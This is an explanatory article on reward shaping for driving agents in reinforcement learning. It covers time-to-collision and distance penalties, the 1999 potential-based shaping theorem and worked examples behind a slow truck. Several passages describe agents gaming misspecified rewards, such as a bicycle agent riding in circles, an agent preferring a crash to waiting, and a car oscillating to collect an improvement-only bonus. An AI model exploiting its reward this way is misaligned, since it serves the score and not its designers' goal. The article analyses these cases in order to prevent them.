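# Whether time-to-collision and distance terms preserve the optimal driving policy in reinforcement learning

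## What are surrogate safety terms in a driving reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. As the agent acts, a formula gives each moment a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. A driving agent normally practises in a simulator, and its formula usually penalises crashes and rewards progress. Many designers also penalise the agent when a crash seems close, either because the gap to the next vehicle is small or because the two vehicles would collide within a few seconds if neither changed speed. Traffic engineers use quantities such as this gap and the time until collision to judge danger without waiting for crashes, and call them surrogate safety measures. A surrogate safety term is a part of the reward that depends on one of these measures.

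The reward function guides learning and also determines which driving policy is optimal, so adding a term to guide learning can change the optimal policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which added terms always preserve the optimal policy, and the usual safety terms do not have the required form.

### The driving task as a decision process

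Researchers usually write the task as a Markov decision process. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A state holds everything relevant about one moment, which on a highway includes at least the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle (the car that the agent controls) and of the vehicles near it. An action is a steering angle with a throttle or brake setting, or in coarser designs a whole manoeuvre such as a lane change. T gives the probability of every possible next state after each action, which accounts for the unpredictability of other drivers. R assigns a number to each step.

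"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include any information from the past that affects them. If it included positions but not speeds, it would not determine whether a gap was closing, and time-to-collision would not be a function of the state.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Driving by it produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the return is their weighted sum:

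G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99 per one-second step, a reward 30 steps away counts for about 74% of its original value. At γ = 1, the undiscounted case, all rewards count in full, and their sum can grow without bound. According to Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, the usual conditions for preventing this are that there is a final state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward, and that every policy eventually reaches it. For a car, arrival and a crash both end the episode. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists both among the common stopping conditions in roughly 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator. It also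 lists time limits, which end the episode even if the policy parks the car on the shoulder permanently.

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over random variation in traffic. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward, and several policies can be optimal under the same reward.

Suppose the designer has chosen a base reward R for what the drive should achieve. A shaping term F is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide learning, so the agent trains on R′ = R + F. This sum defines a new decision process, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states that a policy that is optimal in the new process may be suboptimal in the old one. Policy invariance rules this out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as having the same set of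 optimal policies with or without the shaping rewards. They class it as a safety guarantee, but it protects the learning problem from the shaping term and does not ensure safe driving. If the base reward is bad, the optimal policy will drive badly even when invariance holds. A shaping term that preserves the optimal policies can still make the agent learn faster or slower, and designers add it in the hope of faster learning.

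Knox and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing the two kinds of reward in driving takes some judgement, because designers aren't given a true objective. A designer who objects to near misses in themselves, say because they frighten passengers, should count a penalty for them as part of the base reward. Policy invariance becomes an issue when the designer means the penalty only as a hint about how to avoid crashes.

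### Time-to-collision, headway and distance

Hayward introduced time-to-collision (TTC) in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is. It has a legal definition as well. UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021) reproduces, divides the distance between vehicle and target, along the direction of travel, by their relative speed at that instant:

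TTC = gap / (ego speed − lead speed)

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 30 m behind a truck travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the car's time-to-collision (TTC) is 30/10 = 3 s.

Dividing the gap by the closing speed does not give a usable TTC when the gap is not closing. At equal speeds the divisor is zero, and behind a faster vehicle the result is negative. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, therefore defines TTC as the time until the predicted paths first meet, and as infinity if they never do. Infinity is awkward to use in a program, and papers avoid it in different ways. The reward in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) sets a small minimum for the relative speed, so that a car at matched speed gets a large but finite TTC (a 30 m gap would give 300 s if the minimum were 0.1 m/s). *Reinterpreting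 Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) uses the inverse, 1/TTC, and sets it to 0 when the vehicles are not on a collision course. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) also uses the inverse but lets it go negative.

Time headway is the time the following car needs to reach the point where the lead vehicle is now. Only the follower's speed enters, so for the same car and truck it is 30/25 = 1.2 s. The distance measure is just the gap, 30 m. The three can disagree badly, as a few variations on the same pair of vehicles show:

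| Ego speed | Lead speed | Distance | Time headway | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 15 m/s | 30 m | 1.2 s | 3 s |
| 25 m/s | 5 m/s | 60 m | 2.4 s | 3 s |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 30 m | 2.0 s | infinite |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 5 m | 0.3 s | infinite |

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report a preference for TTC over the other two because a small TTC occurs only in situations that demand an immediate response, while a small gap or headway may be harmless. The second row supports this, since distance and headway both look comfortable although a collision is 3 s away. The last row shows a weakness of TTC. A car 5 m behind a truck at matched speed has an infinite TTC, but if the truck brakes at 5 m/s² and the car takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 2.5 m, the closing speed rises to 5 m/s and TTC drops to 0.5 s. TTC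 depends on a prediction that both vehicles will continue as they are, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* warns that for most prediction models it loses much of its validity at intersections.

A reward term also needs a threshold below which TTC counts as bad. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) uses 1.5 s, the figure proposed in the US Federal Highway Administration's conflict-analysis software. A threshold of 3 s covers many more situations, including plenty that any competent driver resolves easily.

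### Why designers add them

Without surrogate terms, a reward that penalizes only crashes gives the agent little to learn from, because crashes are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that most driving is not safety-critical and teaches the agent almost nothing about safety, so the few informative moments dominate the estimate of how the policy should change and make it very noisy. Near-crashes are more frequent, which is the reason *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) gives for studying surrogate measures. Abouelazm and colleagues also note that a crash penalty alone gives the same score to a drive that nearly ended in a collision and one that kept well clear.

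Feedback also comes late, because much of the value of a drive becomes known only at its end. After an hour of driving, it is hard to tell which of several thousand actions deserves the credit, and Knox and colleagues name this delay as one reason reward shaping is so tempting in driving. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) uses a reward that comes only at the end, with 1 for reaching the goal without a collision and 0 at every step before that. It pairs this with a "teacher" agent that learns from a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, using simulator data that include TTC.

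Designers tend to say openly that they add such terms to help learning. *How to Brake?* (2025), a paper on emergency braking, adds shaping terms "to facilitate learning", including a penalty that combines TTC with distance. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) mixes sparse and dense terms to keep a useful signal early in training, though its main formula has no TTC term. The simulator *SceneFactory* (2026) gives a one-time reward of 45 for reaching the goal and a one-time penalty of 6 for a collision. It also applies six dense terms at every step, including a TTC penalty.

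However, a TTC penalty would not fix every failure of sparse rewards. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), one comparison agent with a sparse collision penalty ended up almost stationary and completed almost none of its routes. A TTC penalty would not have fixed this, because a parked car that nobody is approaching has an infinite TTC and receives no penalty. Such an agent needs an incentive to move, which *SceneFactory* provides by rewarding progress along the route and penalizing speeds below 1 m/s.

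### A car behind a slow truck

A small example lets us calculate what a safety term does. A car comes up behind a slow truck and can follow or overtake it. The base reward is −1 per second of travel and −1000 for a crash, with no discounting, and a crash ends the episode. *SceneFactory* also ends the episode at a crash, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) does so whenever an agent's collision penalty is high enough, on the grounds that a real drive would end there too.

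The crash penalty has to be large because a crash ends the episode, and with it the time penalty. If a crash subtracted only 5 points, an agent facing 20 more seconds of driving would get a higher return by crashing at once. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat a case from Knox and colleagues in which, for this reason, an agent behind a stationary obstacle prefers hitting it to waiting. With a penalty of −1000, crashing would give a higher return only if the agent faced more than a quarter of an hour of further travel.

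Following takes 30 s at matched speed and carries no crash risk. Its return is −30, and its TTC is infinite the whole way. Overtaking takes 20 s. For 4 of those seconds TTC is under 3 s, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in a crash. If the crash comes t seconds in, the expected return is

0.999 × (−20) + 0.001 × (−1000 − t),

which lies between −20.98 and −21 for any t up to 20. Call it −21. Overtaking beats following by 9 points and is the optimal policy under the base reward.

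These numbers are invented, and the crash penalty is unrealistically low, equal to about 17 minutes of travel time. If the designer raised it from 1,000 seconds to 10,000, or kept it at 1,000 but estimated that one overtaking attempt in 100 ends in a crash, both options would score about −30. The argument depends on the reward setting some exchange rate between time and crashes, and on the risk being worth taking at the rate used here.

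An agent in training has to learn the crash probability from its attempts. In 1,000 attempts at overtaking, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crash. The average return over those attempts has a standard error of about 1 point, as large as the contribution of crashes to the expected return. If the road were worse and one attempt in 50 ended in a crash, overtaking would return about −40 and following would be the better policy. Even then, an agent would have a 13% chance of completing its first 100 attempts without a crash, and its experience up to that point would favor overtaking. The low TTC, by contrast, occurs for 4 seconds in every completed attempt.

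So a designer has good reason to penalize those seconds. The penalty would apply only to overtaking, because TTC stays infinite while following, and overtaking scores only 9 points more than following. Whether overtaking remains optimal after the TTC term is added to the reward depends on the term's form and size.

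## Which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. (Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), put the circles around the goal.)

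The agent gained reward by circling because moving away from the goal carried no penalty. On a circle with a radius of 20 meters, the bicycle gets 40 meters closer to the goal in one half of the lap and 40 meters further away in the other. The agent therefore received the bonus for 40 meters of progress on every lap and could keep circling without ever reaching the goal.

Penalizing an agent for retreating from a goal at the same rate as it is rewarded for approaching stops it from gaining reward by moving back and forth. Klassen gives an example with a short line of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every step loses 1 point. If each step towards the goal earns 3 extra points, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more than it could by going to the goal. If each step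 back also loses 3 extra points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the added rewards.

### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell generalized this repair. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and for each step from a state s to a next state s′ add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward. Φ is the potential function, and F is a potential-based term. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that with any such term, every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and vice versa. If the episode can end, setting Φ to zero in every terminal state keeps the result intact.

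The same policies remain optimal even when Φ is a poor guide. For example, a potential that falls as the car nears its destination may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, credits Porteus with a similar, earlier theorem from outside machine learning, dated 1975 and called the "transformation method".

### Adding up the term along a drive

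The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along one path. For a path of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the general case, in which the shaping rewards over T steps add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whichever states come in between.

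The policy has no influence on the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) changes every policy's return by the same amount. On an endless drive with γ below 1, the other term, γ^TΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded, meaning its values stay between two fixed limits. Jenner and colleagues warn that the potential form alone does not guarantee an unchanged optimal policy if Φ is unbounded. Suppose γ is 1/2 and Φ doubles with every step in one direction. Then γ^TΦ(s_T) stays constant for an agent that keeps going that way, and the agent keeps an extra reward. Raw time-to-collision would also be an unsuitable potential, because it is infinite whenever the gap is not closing.

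The truck example has no discounting. Suppose Φ is −3 when the car comes up behind the truck and 0 when the drive ends, whether the car arrives or crashes. The term then adds 0 − (−3) = 3 points to every drive, regardless of the values Φ takes along the way. Following goes from −30 to −27 and overtaking from −21 to −18, so overtaking is still 9 points better.

Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping* that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop have to sum to zero, so a bicycle gains nothing by circling. With discounting, the sum need not be zero. At γ = 0.99, a car that stays in a state with Φ = −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points per step. If it stays forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10 points. Every endless path from that state has the same shaping return, −Φ(s₀) = 10, so staying has no advantage over leaving.

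This balance depends on the γ in the formula, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Without it, the added reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) is an ordinary reward at every step for being in states with a high potential. It is small when γ is close to 1, but no later term cancels it.

### The proof by the Bellman equation

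The slides by Klassen give a different proof, which compares the actions available in one state instead of adding up a whole path. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and max selects the best next action a′. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

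Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The added reward is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward R + F. With discounting and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal Q-value under the new reward. (Klassen notes that the undiscounted case needs separate treatment of the terminal state.) Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it changes the values of braking, steering and accelerating in state s by the same amount, and the best action remains the same.

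### Near-optimal policies and the whole ranking

Both arguments prove more than the theorem requires. For every policy, the expected return from a state s under R + F is the expected return under R minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the policy, subtracting it preserves the order of the policies' returns and the differences between them.

This matters in practice because training a driving agent rarely produces an exactly optimal policy. If the shaping term preserved only the optimal policy, a policy that came close to optimal under R + F might still be poor under R. With a potential-based term, an agent whose return is 2 points below the best possible under the shaped reward is also exactly 2 points below the best possible under the base reward.

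Jenner and colleagues show that if an added term F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every possible base reward, it also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. When the base reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must still be optimal after F is added and becomes the only reward, so F must give every policy the same expected return. Adding F to any other base reward therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

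### Are there any other harmless terms?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. According to the course notes *Inverse RL*, if F is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities T and a base reward R for which no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The proof constructs such a case. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use a version with three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where the task ends, or it can go there through s₂. The detour earns more or less shaping reward than the direct route, by the amount

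Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If Δ were zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, setting Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃) would put F into the potential form. So if F does not have that form, Δ is nonzero for some s₁ and s₂. Suppose Δ is 4 there, meaning F adds 4 more points to the detour than to the direct route, and suppose the base reward R gives 2 points for the direct route and none for the detour. The direct route is then 2 points better under R, but the detour is 2 points better under R + F. The same construction works for a term that gives different rewards for two actions with the same result. In that case, the base reward favors the action with the smaller added reward by half the difference.

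The proof chooses the base reward after F, solely so that adding F changes the optimal policy. The theorem therefore does not imply that a term without the potential form changes the optimal policy when a designer has one simulator and one base reward. *Inverse RL* likewise notes that more terms may leave the optimal policy unchanged once the dynamics and the base reward are fixed.

Suppose the designer in the truck example adds a bonus of 1 point for every completed overtake. This bonus is not potential-based, because two drives can reach the same state with different numbers of overtakes and so collect different totals. Overtaking is still the better choice, since the bonus raises its return from −21 to about −20 while following stays at −30. An added term would have to favor following by more than 9 points to reverse that choice. Because the bonus is not potential-based, the designer has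 to make this comparison for the specific task and repeat it whenever the traffic or the base reward changes.

### Does it help to know how cars move?

The proof of the 1999 converse works only if the possible dynamics include ones in which any action can lead from any state to any other. This assumption looks odd for driving, because it would let a car 300 m behind the truck be 5 m behind it one step later. Designers of driving agents know that such jumps are impossible, and they might hope that ruling them out would allow more reward terms that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

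Ruling out impossible transitions mostly does not add to the reward terms that preserve the optimal policy. Jenner and colleagues start from a list of possible transitions and consider every task that uses only those. They assume discounting, bounded rewards and a condition they call "distinguishing actions". If a state can lead to two different next states, this condition requires the list to allow one action to lead to one of them and a different action to lead to the other. A car that can either brake or accelerate behind a truck meets this condition for the size of the gap. Under these assumptions, the only terms that preserve the optimal policies in all these tasks are still those with a bounded potential.

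The list in this result shows which transitions are impossible, but not which events are beyond the agent's control. For example, a penalty for every second of rain on a drive of fixed length is not potential-based, since two drives can begin and end in the same state with different amounts of rain in between. The penalty still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because no policy affects the weather. This exception does not apply to safety terms based on distance or time-to-collision, because the car's braking and steering change both.

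Jenner and colleagues compare their result to conservative forces in physics. Gravity is conservative because it is the gradient of a potential, so the energy needed to lift a weight against it depends only on the starting and ending heights. Similarly, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is a discounted gradient of Φ from one state to the next, and the return from F is the discounted sum of these gradients along the path. A plain bonus for approaching the goal does depend on the route, since a bicycle riding in a circle earns the bonus while approaching the goal and loses nothing while moving away.

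The comparison also gives a test for whether a term is potential-based. In physics, a conservative force has no curl, or local circulation. The equivalent check for rewards is to compare the total discounted shaping rewards of two two-step routes with the same start and end. If the totals differ, the term is not potential-based. If they match for all such pairs, this proves that the term is potential-based only if any two steps out of a state can each be followed by a step to a common state. Driving does not generally meet this condition, because after one car has braked for a step and another has accelerated, one more step will not usually bring them to the same position and speed. On a road, the test can therefore show that a term is not potential-based, but passing it does not prove that the term is.

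### Potentials as initial estimates

A potential-based term pays out real rewards during training and yet has no effect on what is optimal. In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an explanation of how this works inside a learning algorithm. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the error

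r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fixed fraction of it to Q(s, a).

Two such learners make identical updates for as long as they have identical experiences if one starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping term, while the other starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s and receives no shaping term. In the truck example, suppose that Φ is a guess at the return still to come, that it is −20 in the present state and −18 one second later, and that the reward for that second of travel is −1. The shaped learner's error is −1 + (−18 + 20) + 0 − 0 = 1, and the other learner's error is −1 − 18 + 20 = 1. Both make the same change to their tables, so the tables still differ by exactly Φ and the next errors are also equal. By induction, the same is true of every later update.

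They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to each of those values. According to Wiewiora, nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, and taking it most of the time with an occasional random choice. The proof also applies to Sarsa, the type of algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

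The potential acts as a first estimate of how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. A poor estimate slows training, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential also depends on the learner's initial Q-values. A plain penalty can't be replaced by an initial estimate, because it enters the error every time the agent visits the penalized state, however long training lasts, and becomes part of what the agent learns to predict.

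For a task with a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values to Φ instead of changing the reward. Positions and speeds on a road are continuous, so a driving agent usually uses a neural network, which has no table entries to set to Φ. Wiewiora expects that the shaping term may still be useful in such tasks.

### Several learning cars

So far, other drivers have been part of the dynamics, with fixed probabilities of braking or changing lanes. But when several cars are learning at once, those probabilities change during training. There is also no single optimal policy to preserve, because the best way for one car to drive depends on how the others drive.

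Lu and colleagues treat this situation as a stochastic game, in which the next state and each player's reward depend on the actions of all players. The usual counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each car, such that no car can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based terms leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. Each car may have its own potential function, provided that each function is zero in terminal states. They also proved the converse, again in the sense that any other kind of term changes the equilibria in at least one game.

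The reason is similar to that in the single-car case. If all the other cars keep their policies, they are again part of the dynamics for the remaining car. Its shaping term then shifts the return of all its policies by the same amount, so a policy change that didn't increase its return without the term still doesn't.

A game can have several equilibria, however, and the result does not determine which one the cars will learn. Suppose one car wants to merge in front of another. The car on the main road yields in one equilibrium, and the merging car waits in another. Potential-based terms preserve both, but they affect early learning, so they could influence which one emerges. The guarantee also requires every learning car's term to have the potential form. If a designer gives even one car a plain penalty that changes its behavior, the best policies for the cars around it can change too.

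## Why do the usual safety terms fail the condition?

Most safety terms in driving rewards are penalties. The agent loses points at every step in which time-to-collision or distance is unsafe, and it gets nothing back when the danger has passed. By contrast, under a potential-based term, an undiscounted agent that loses points on entering a state regains them when it returns to its previous state. Some designers use bonuses or multipliers instead, and these also fail the condition, though not all for the same reason.

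### The forms in use

The simplest form is a fixed penalty of c points below a threshold τ:

F = −c if TTC < τ, and 0 otherwise

*Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts 50 points from the reward for a collision and 5 points when time-to-collision is below 1.8 s. The smaller penalty is the same at 1.7 s as at 0.2 s.

A ramp penalty grows as the situation worsens. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses (TTC/4)² − 1 below 4 s, which falls from 0 at the threshold to −1 as TTC reaches zero. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses log(TTC/7) below 7 s, which has no lower limit. Its threshold comes from recorded human driving, where about a tenth of the TTC values in car-following were below 7 s. *Bilateral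 Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) uses the same logarithm with a threshold of 4 s, and *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) uses a threshold of 1.5 s. At a TTC of 3 s, the three logarithmic penalties are −0.85, −0.29 and 0, respectively.

A ramp can also be based on distance. In *Developing Driving Strategies Efficiently* (2023), the term is −1 when the car in front is very close and rises linearly to 0 at 23.3 m, the average gap in the traffic data the study used.

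Abouelazm and colleagues' general formula for TTC terms also allows an inverse penalty of −1/TTC below the threshold. This penalty is −0.33 at 3 s, −1 at 1 s and −2 at 0.5 s. Unlike the ramps, it jumps at the threshold.

Other designers reward safety instead of penalizing danger. Delavari and colleagues found one CARLA reward function that gives a small bonus for every collision-free step and another that rewards clearance from the nearest object. The TTC version of the first gives +b whenever TTC is at least τ. This is equivalent to a constant bonus of b at every step, minus a fixed penalty of b at every unsafe step.

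A bonus can also depend on change. If TTC′ is the value after the step, an improvement-only bonus is

F = max(0, TTC′ − TTC)

The last form is a factor f that multiplies the reward for progress. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) halves the progress reward when a constant-speed forecast shows a collision within one second. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a factor that varies with TTC between 0.5 s and 3 s and never drops below 0.1, and it subtracts a separate penalty when TTC is under 0.95 s. Multiplying progress by f is equivalent to adding F = −(1 − f) × progress to the full progress reward.

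### A loop behind the truck

An undiscounted potential-based term sums to zero over every loop, so a term with a nonzero sum over any one loop is not potential-based.

Suppose the truck holds 15 m/s on a long uniform road and the car follows 65 m behind at the same speed. The state consists of the gap and the two speeds. The car then does the following:

- It accelerates at 2 m/s² for 5 s, reaching 25 m/s with a gap of 40 m.
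- It holds that speed for 2 s, and the gap shrinks to 20 m.
- It brakes at 5 m/s² for 3 s, down to 10 m/s. The gap reaches its minimum of 10 m on the way.
- It holds 10 m/s for 8 s while the truck pulls ahead.
- It accelerates at 1 m/s² for 5 s, back to 15 m/s and a gap of 65 m.

The loop takes 23 s. The car gets one reward per second, calculated from the state at the end of that second. Two of these states have a TTC below 3 s (2 s and 2.5 s). The middle column below shows the total of each kind of term over the loop, and the right-hand column shows the same total for a car that holds its 65 m gap for 23 s.

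| Added reward per second | Closing up and dropping back | Holding the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 if TTC < 3 s | −2 | 0 |
| (TTC/3)² − 1 if TTC < 3 s | −0.86 | 0 |
| −1/TTC if TTC < 3 s | −0.90 | 0 |
| (gap − 25)/20 if gap < 25 m | −2.75 | 0 |
| +1 if TTC ≥ 3 s | +21 | +23 |
| +0.01 per metre of gap | +9.45 | +14.95 |
| max(0, TTC′ − TTC), with TTC capped at 10 s | +8 | 0 |
| Progress at 0.1 points per metre, halved if TTC < 3 s (change only) | −2.38 | 0 |

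Every term has a nonzero total in the middle column, so none is potential-based. A plain penalty is never positive, so its total is negative over any loop that passes through a penalized state. Changing the threshold, the weight or the shape of the ramp does not fix this.

The car ends the "loop" 345 m further along the road than it started, so if the state includes position, a potential could depend on position too, and the sum over the loop need not be zero. The right-hand column therefore compares two cars that start at the same place and, 23 s later, have both reached the same place, at the same speed and behind the same truck. A potential-based term would have to give them equal totals, whatever the potential depends on, and none of the terms in the table does.

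This comparison also works with discounting if both paths have the same number of steps. Otherwise, discounting would weight the same final potential differently on each path. Jenner and colleagues call a reward that passes this test for all such pairs of paths "finitely conservative".

Without discounting, passing the test on every loop is also enough if the car can get from any state to any other before the episode ends. Let Φ(s) be the sum of the added rewards along a route from a fixed reference state to s. If two routes to s had different sums, adding the same return route to each would make two loops, and at least one would have a nonzero sum and fail the test. So Φ(s) does not depend on the route, and the added reward for each step is the change in Φ. Terminal states, such as crashes, need a separate check because no route leads back from them.

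The time-to-collision factor in *CaRL* also depends on past events. In the CARLA simulator, a violation halves the progress reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 s at the rate used in training. Two cars in identical traffic can therefore receive different rewards for the same manoeuvre because one of them had a violation half a minute earlier. Unless the state records how much of the 50 s remains, the factor is not a function of the state and the action.

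### Terms that depend only on the current state

A TTC penalty depends on the state and not on where the car goes next. If any state can follow any other, a short proof shows that such a term can be potential-based only if it is constant. Write the term as g(s) and suppose that it has the required form:

g(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every s and every s′

If s is fixed and s′ varies, the left side, g(s), does not change, so Φ(s′) must be the same number k for all next states. Since any state can be a next state, Φ equals k everywhere, and g(s) = γk − k = −(1 − γ)k. This value is the same in every state, and it is zero without discounting. A term that depends only on the next state fails for the same reason, with s varied instead of s′.

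Cars cannot jump between arbitrary states, and on a real road there is an exception to the result. A term equal to minus the closing speed depends only on the current state and is not constant, and yet, without discounting, it is potential-based for a car behind a truck at constant speed. In the loop above, the closing speeds at the start of each second add up to 55 m/s while the car approaches and −55 m/s while it falls back, so the total is zero. (With one-second steps and constant acceleration within each step, the exact potential is the gap in metres plus half the closing speed in metres per second.)

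This term meets the condition because it adds reward while the gap is opening, offsetting what it subtracted while the gap was closing. The usual TTC penalty is zero for every opening gap, since TTC is then infinite, so it has no positive values to offset the negative ones.

### When a constant matters

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best in a discounted task that never ends. Knox and colleagues describe a lane-change reward that includes +1 at every step, with γ = 0.99 and no way for the episode to end. The constant adds the same 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points to every policy's return.

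If the agent's driving affects when the episode ends, it also affects how many times the agent receives the constant. In the truck example, suppose the designer adds 1 point for every second of driving, which exactly cancels the time penalty. Following goes from −30 to 0, while overtaking goes from −21 to about −1, because it lasts 10 seconds less and so earns 10 fewer bonus points. Following is now the better policy, although the bonus is the same every second and does not depend on the truck. A bonus per safe step contains such a constant, so it can favor long drives even on roads where TTC is never low.

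The theorem's condition on terminal states explains this. A constant c has the potential form if Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but Φ must be zero once the episode has ended, so a potential-based term would have to give c/(1 − γ) instead of c on the final step. Knox and colleagues also describe a reward for crossing intersections that includes −0.01 at every 0.2 s step, again with γ = 0.99. In potential-based form, the last step would give −1, and the discounted total would be −1 however long the crossing took. As published, the constant's discounted total is −0.22 if the car arrives after 5 s and −0.63 if it arrives after 20 s. The constant therefore favors quick crossings, which the designers presumably want, but this makes it part of the objective.

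Jaeger and colleagues added a constant to the reward at each step to change how their planners drove. Their training scenes in the nuPlan simulator last 15 s, and a car that completed its route early had no more reward to lose by crashing. The trained planners drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. With a survival bonus of 0.4 points at each of the 150 steps, a crash halfway through a scene forfeits 30 points.

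### Bonuses for improvement only

The improvement-only bonus is the closest of these terms to a potential-based one. Without the max, TTC′ − TTC is a difference of potentials, provided TTC is capped to keep it finite. In the loop above, the capped TTC falls from 10 s to 2 s and rises back to 10 s, so the difference without the max would be −8 and then +8. The max removes the −8 and keeps the +8, as in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle task, where the agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away.

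A car can earn the bonus with much smaller movements than those in the loop. For example, a car following the truck 11 m behind at the same speed can accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second, brake at the same rate for two seconds and accelerate again for one. The gap goes from 11 m to 10, 9, 10 and back to 11 m. After the first second, the closing speed is 2 m/s and TTC is 5 s. One second later, the speeds match again and TTC returns to its cap of 10 s, which earns 5 points. The car loses 4 points for the 4 s of travel time, so it gains 1 point per cycle. If the cycle adds no crash risk and the episode has no time limit, the car can keep increasing its return by staying behind the truck instead of arriving.

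Such a bonus may have a good purpose. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) rewards a robot arm for every reduction in its distance to the goal and adds no penalty for an increase, so that the arm is free to make detours around obstacles. A potential-based term would subtract reward as the arm moved away from the goal and add it back as the arm returned. It would not change the detour's total reward and, unlike Hao's bonus, would not reward the arm for moving back and forth.

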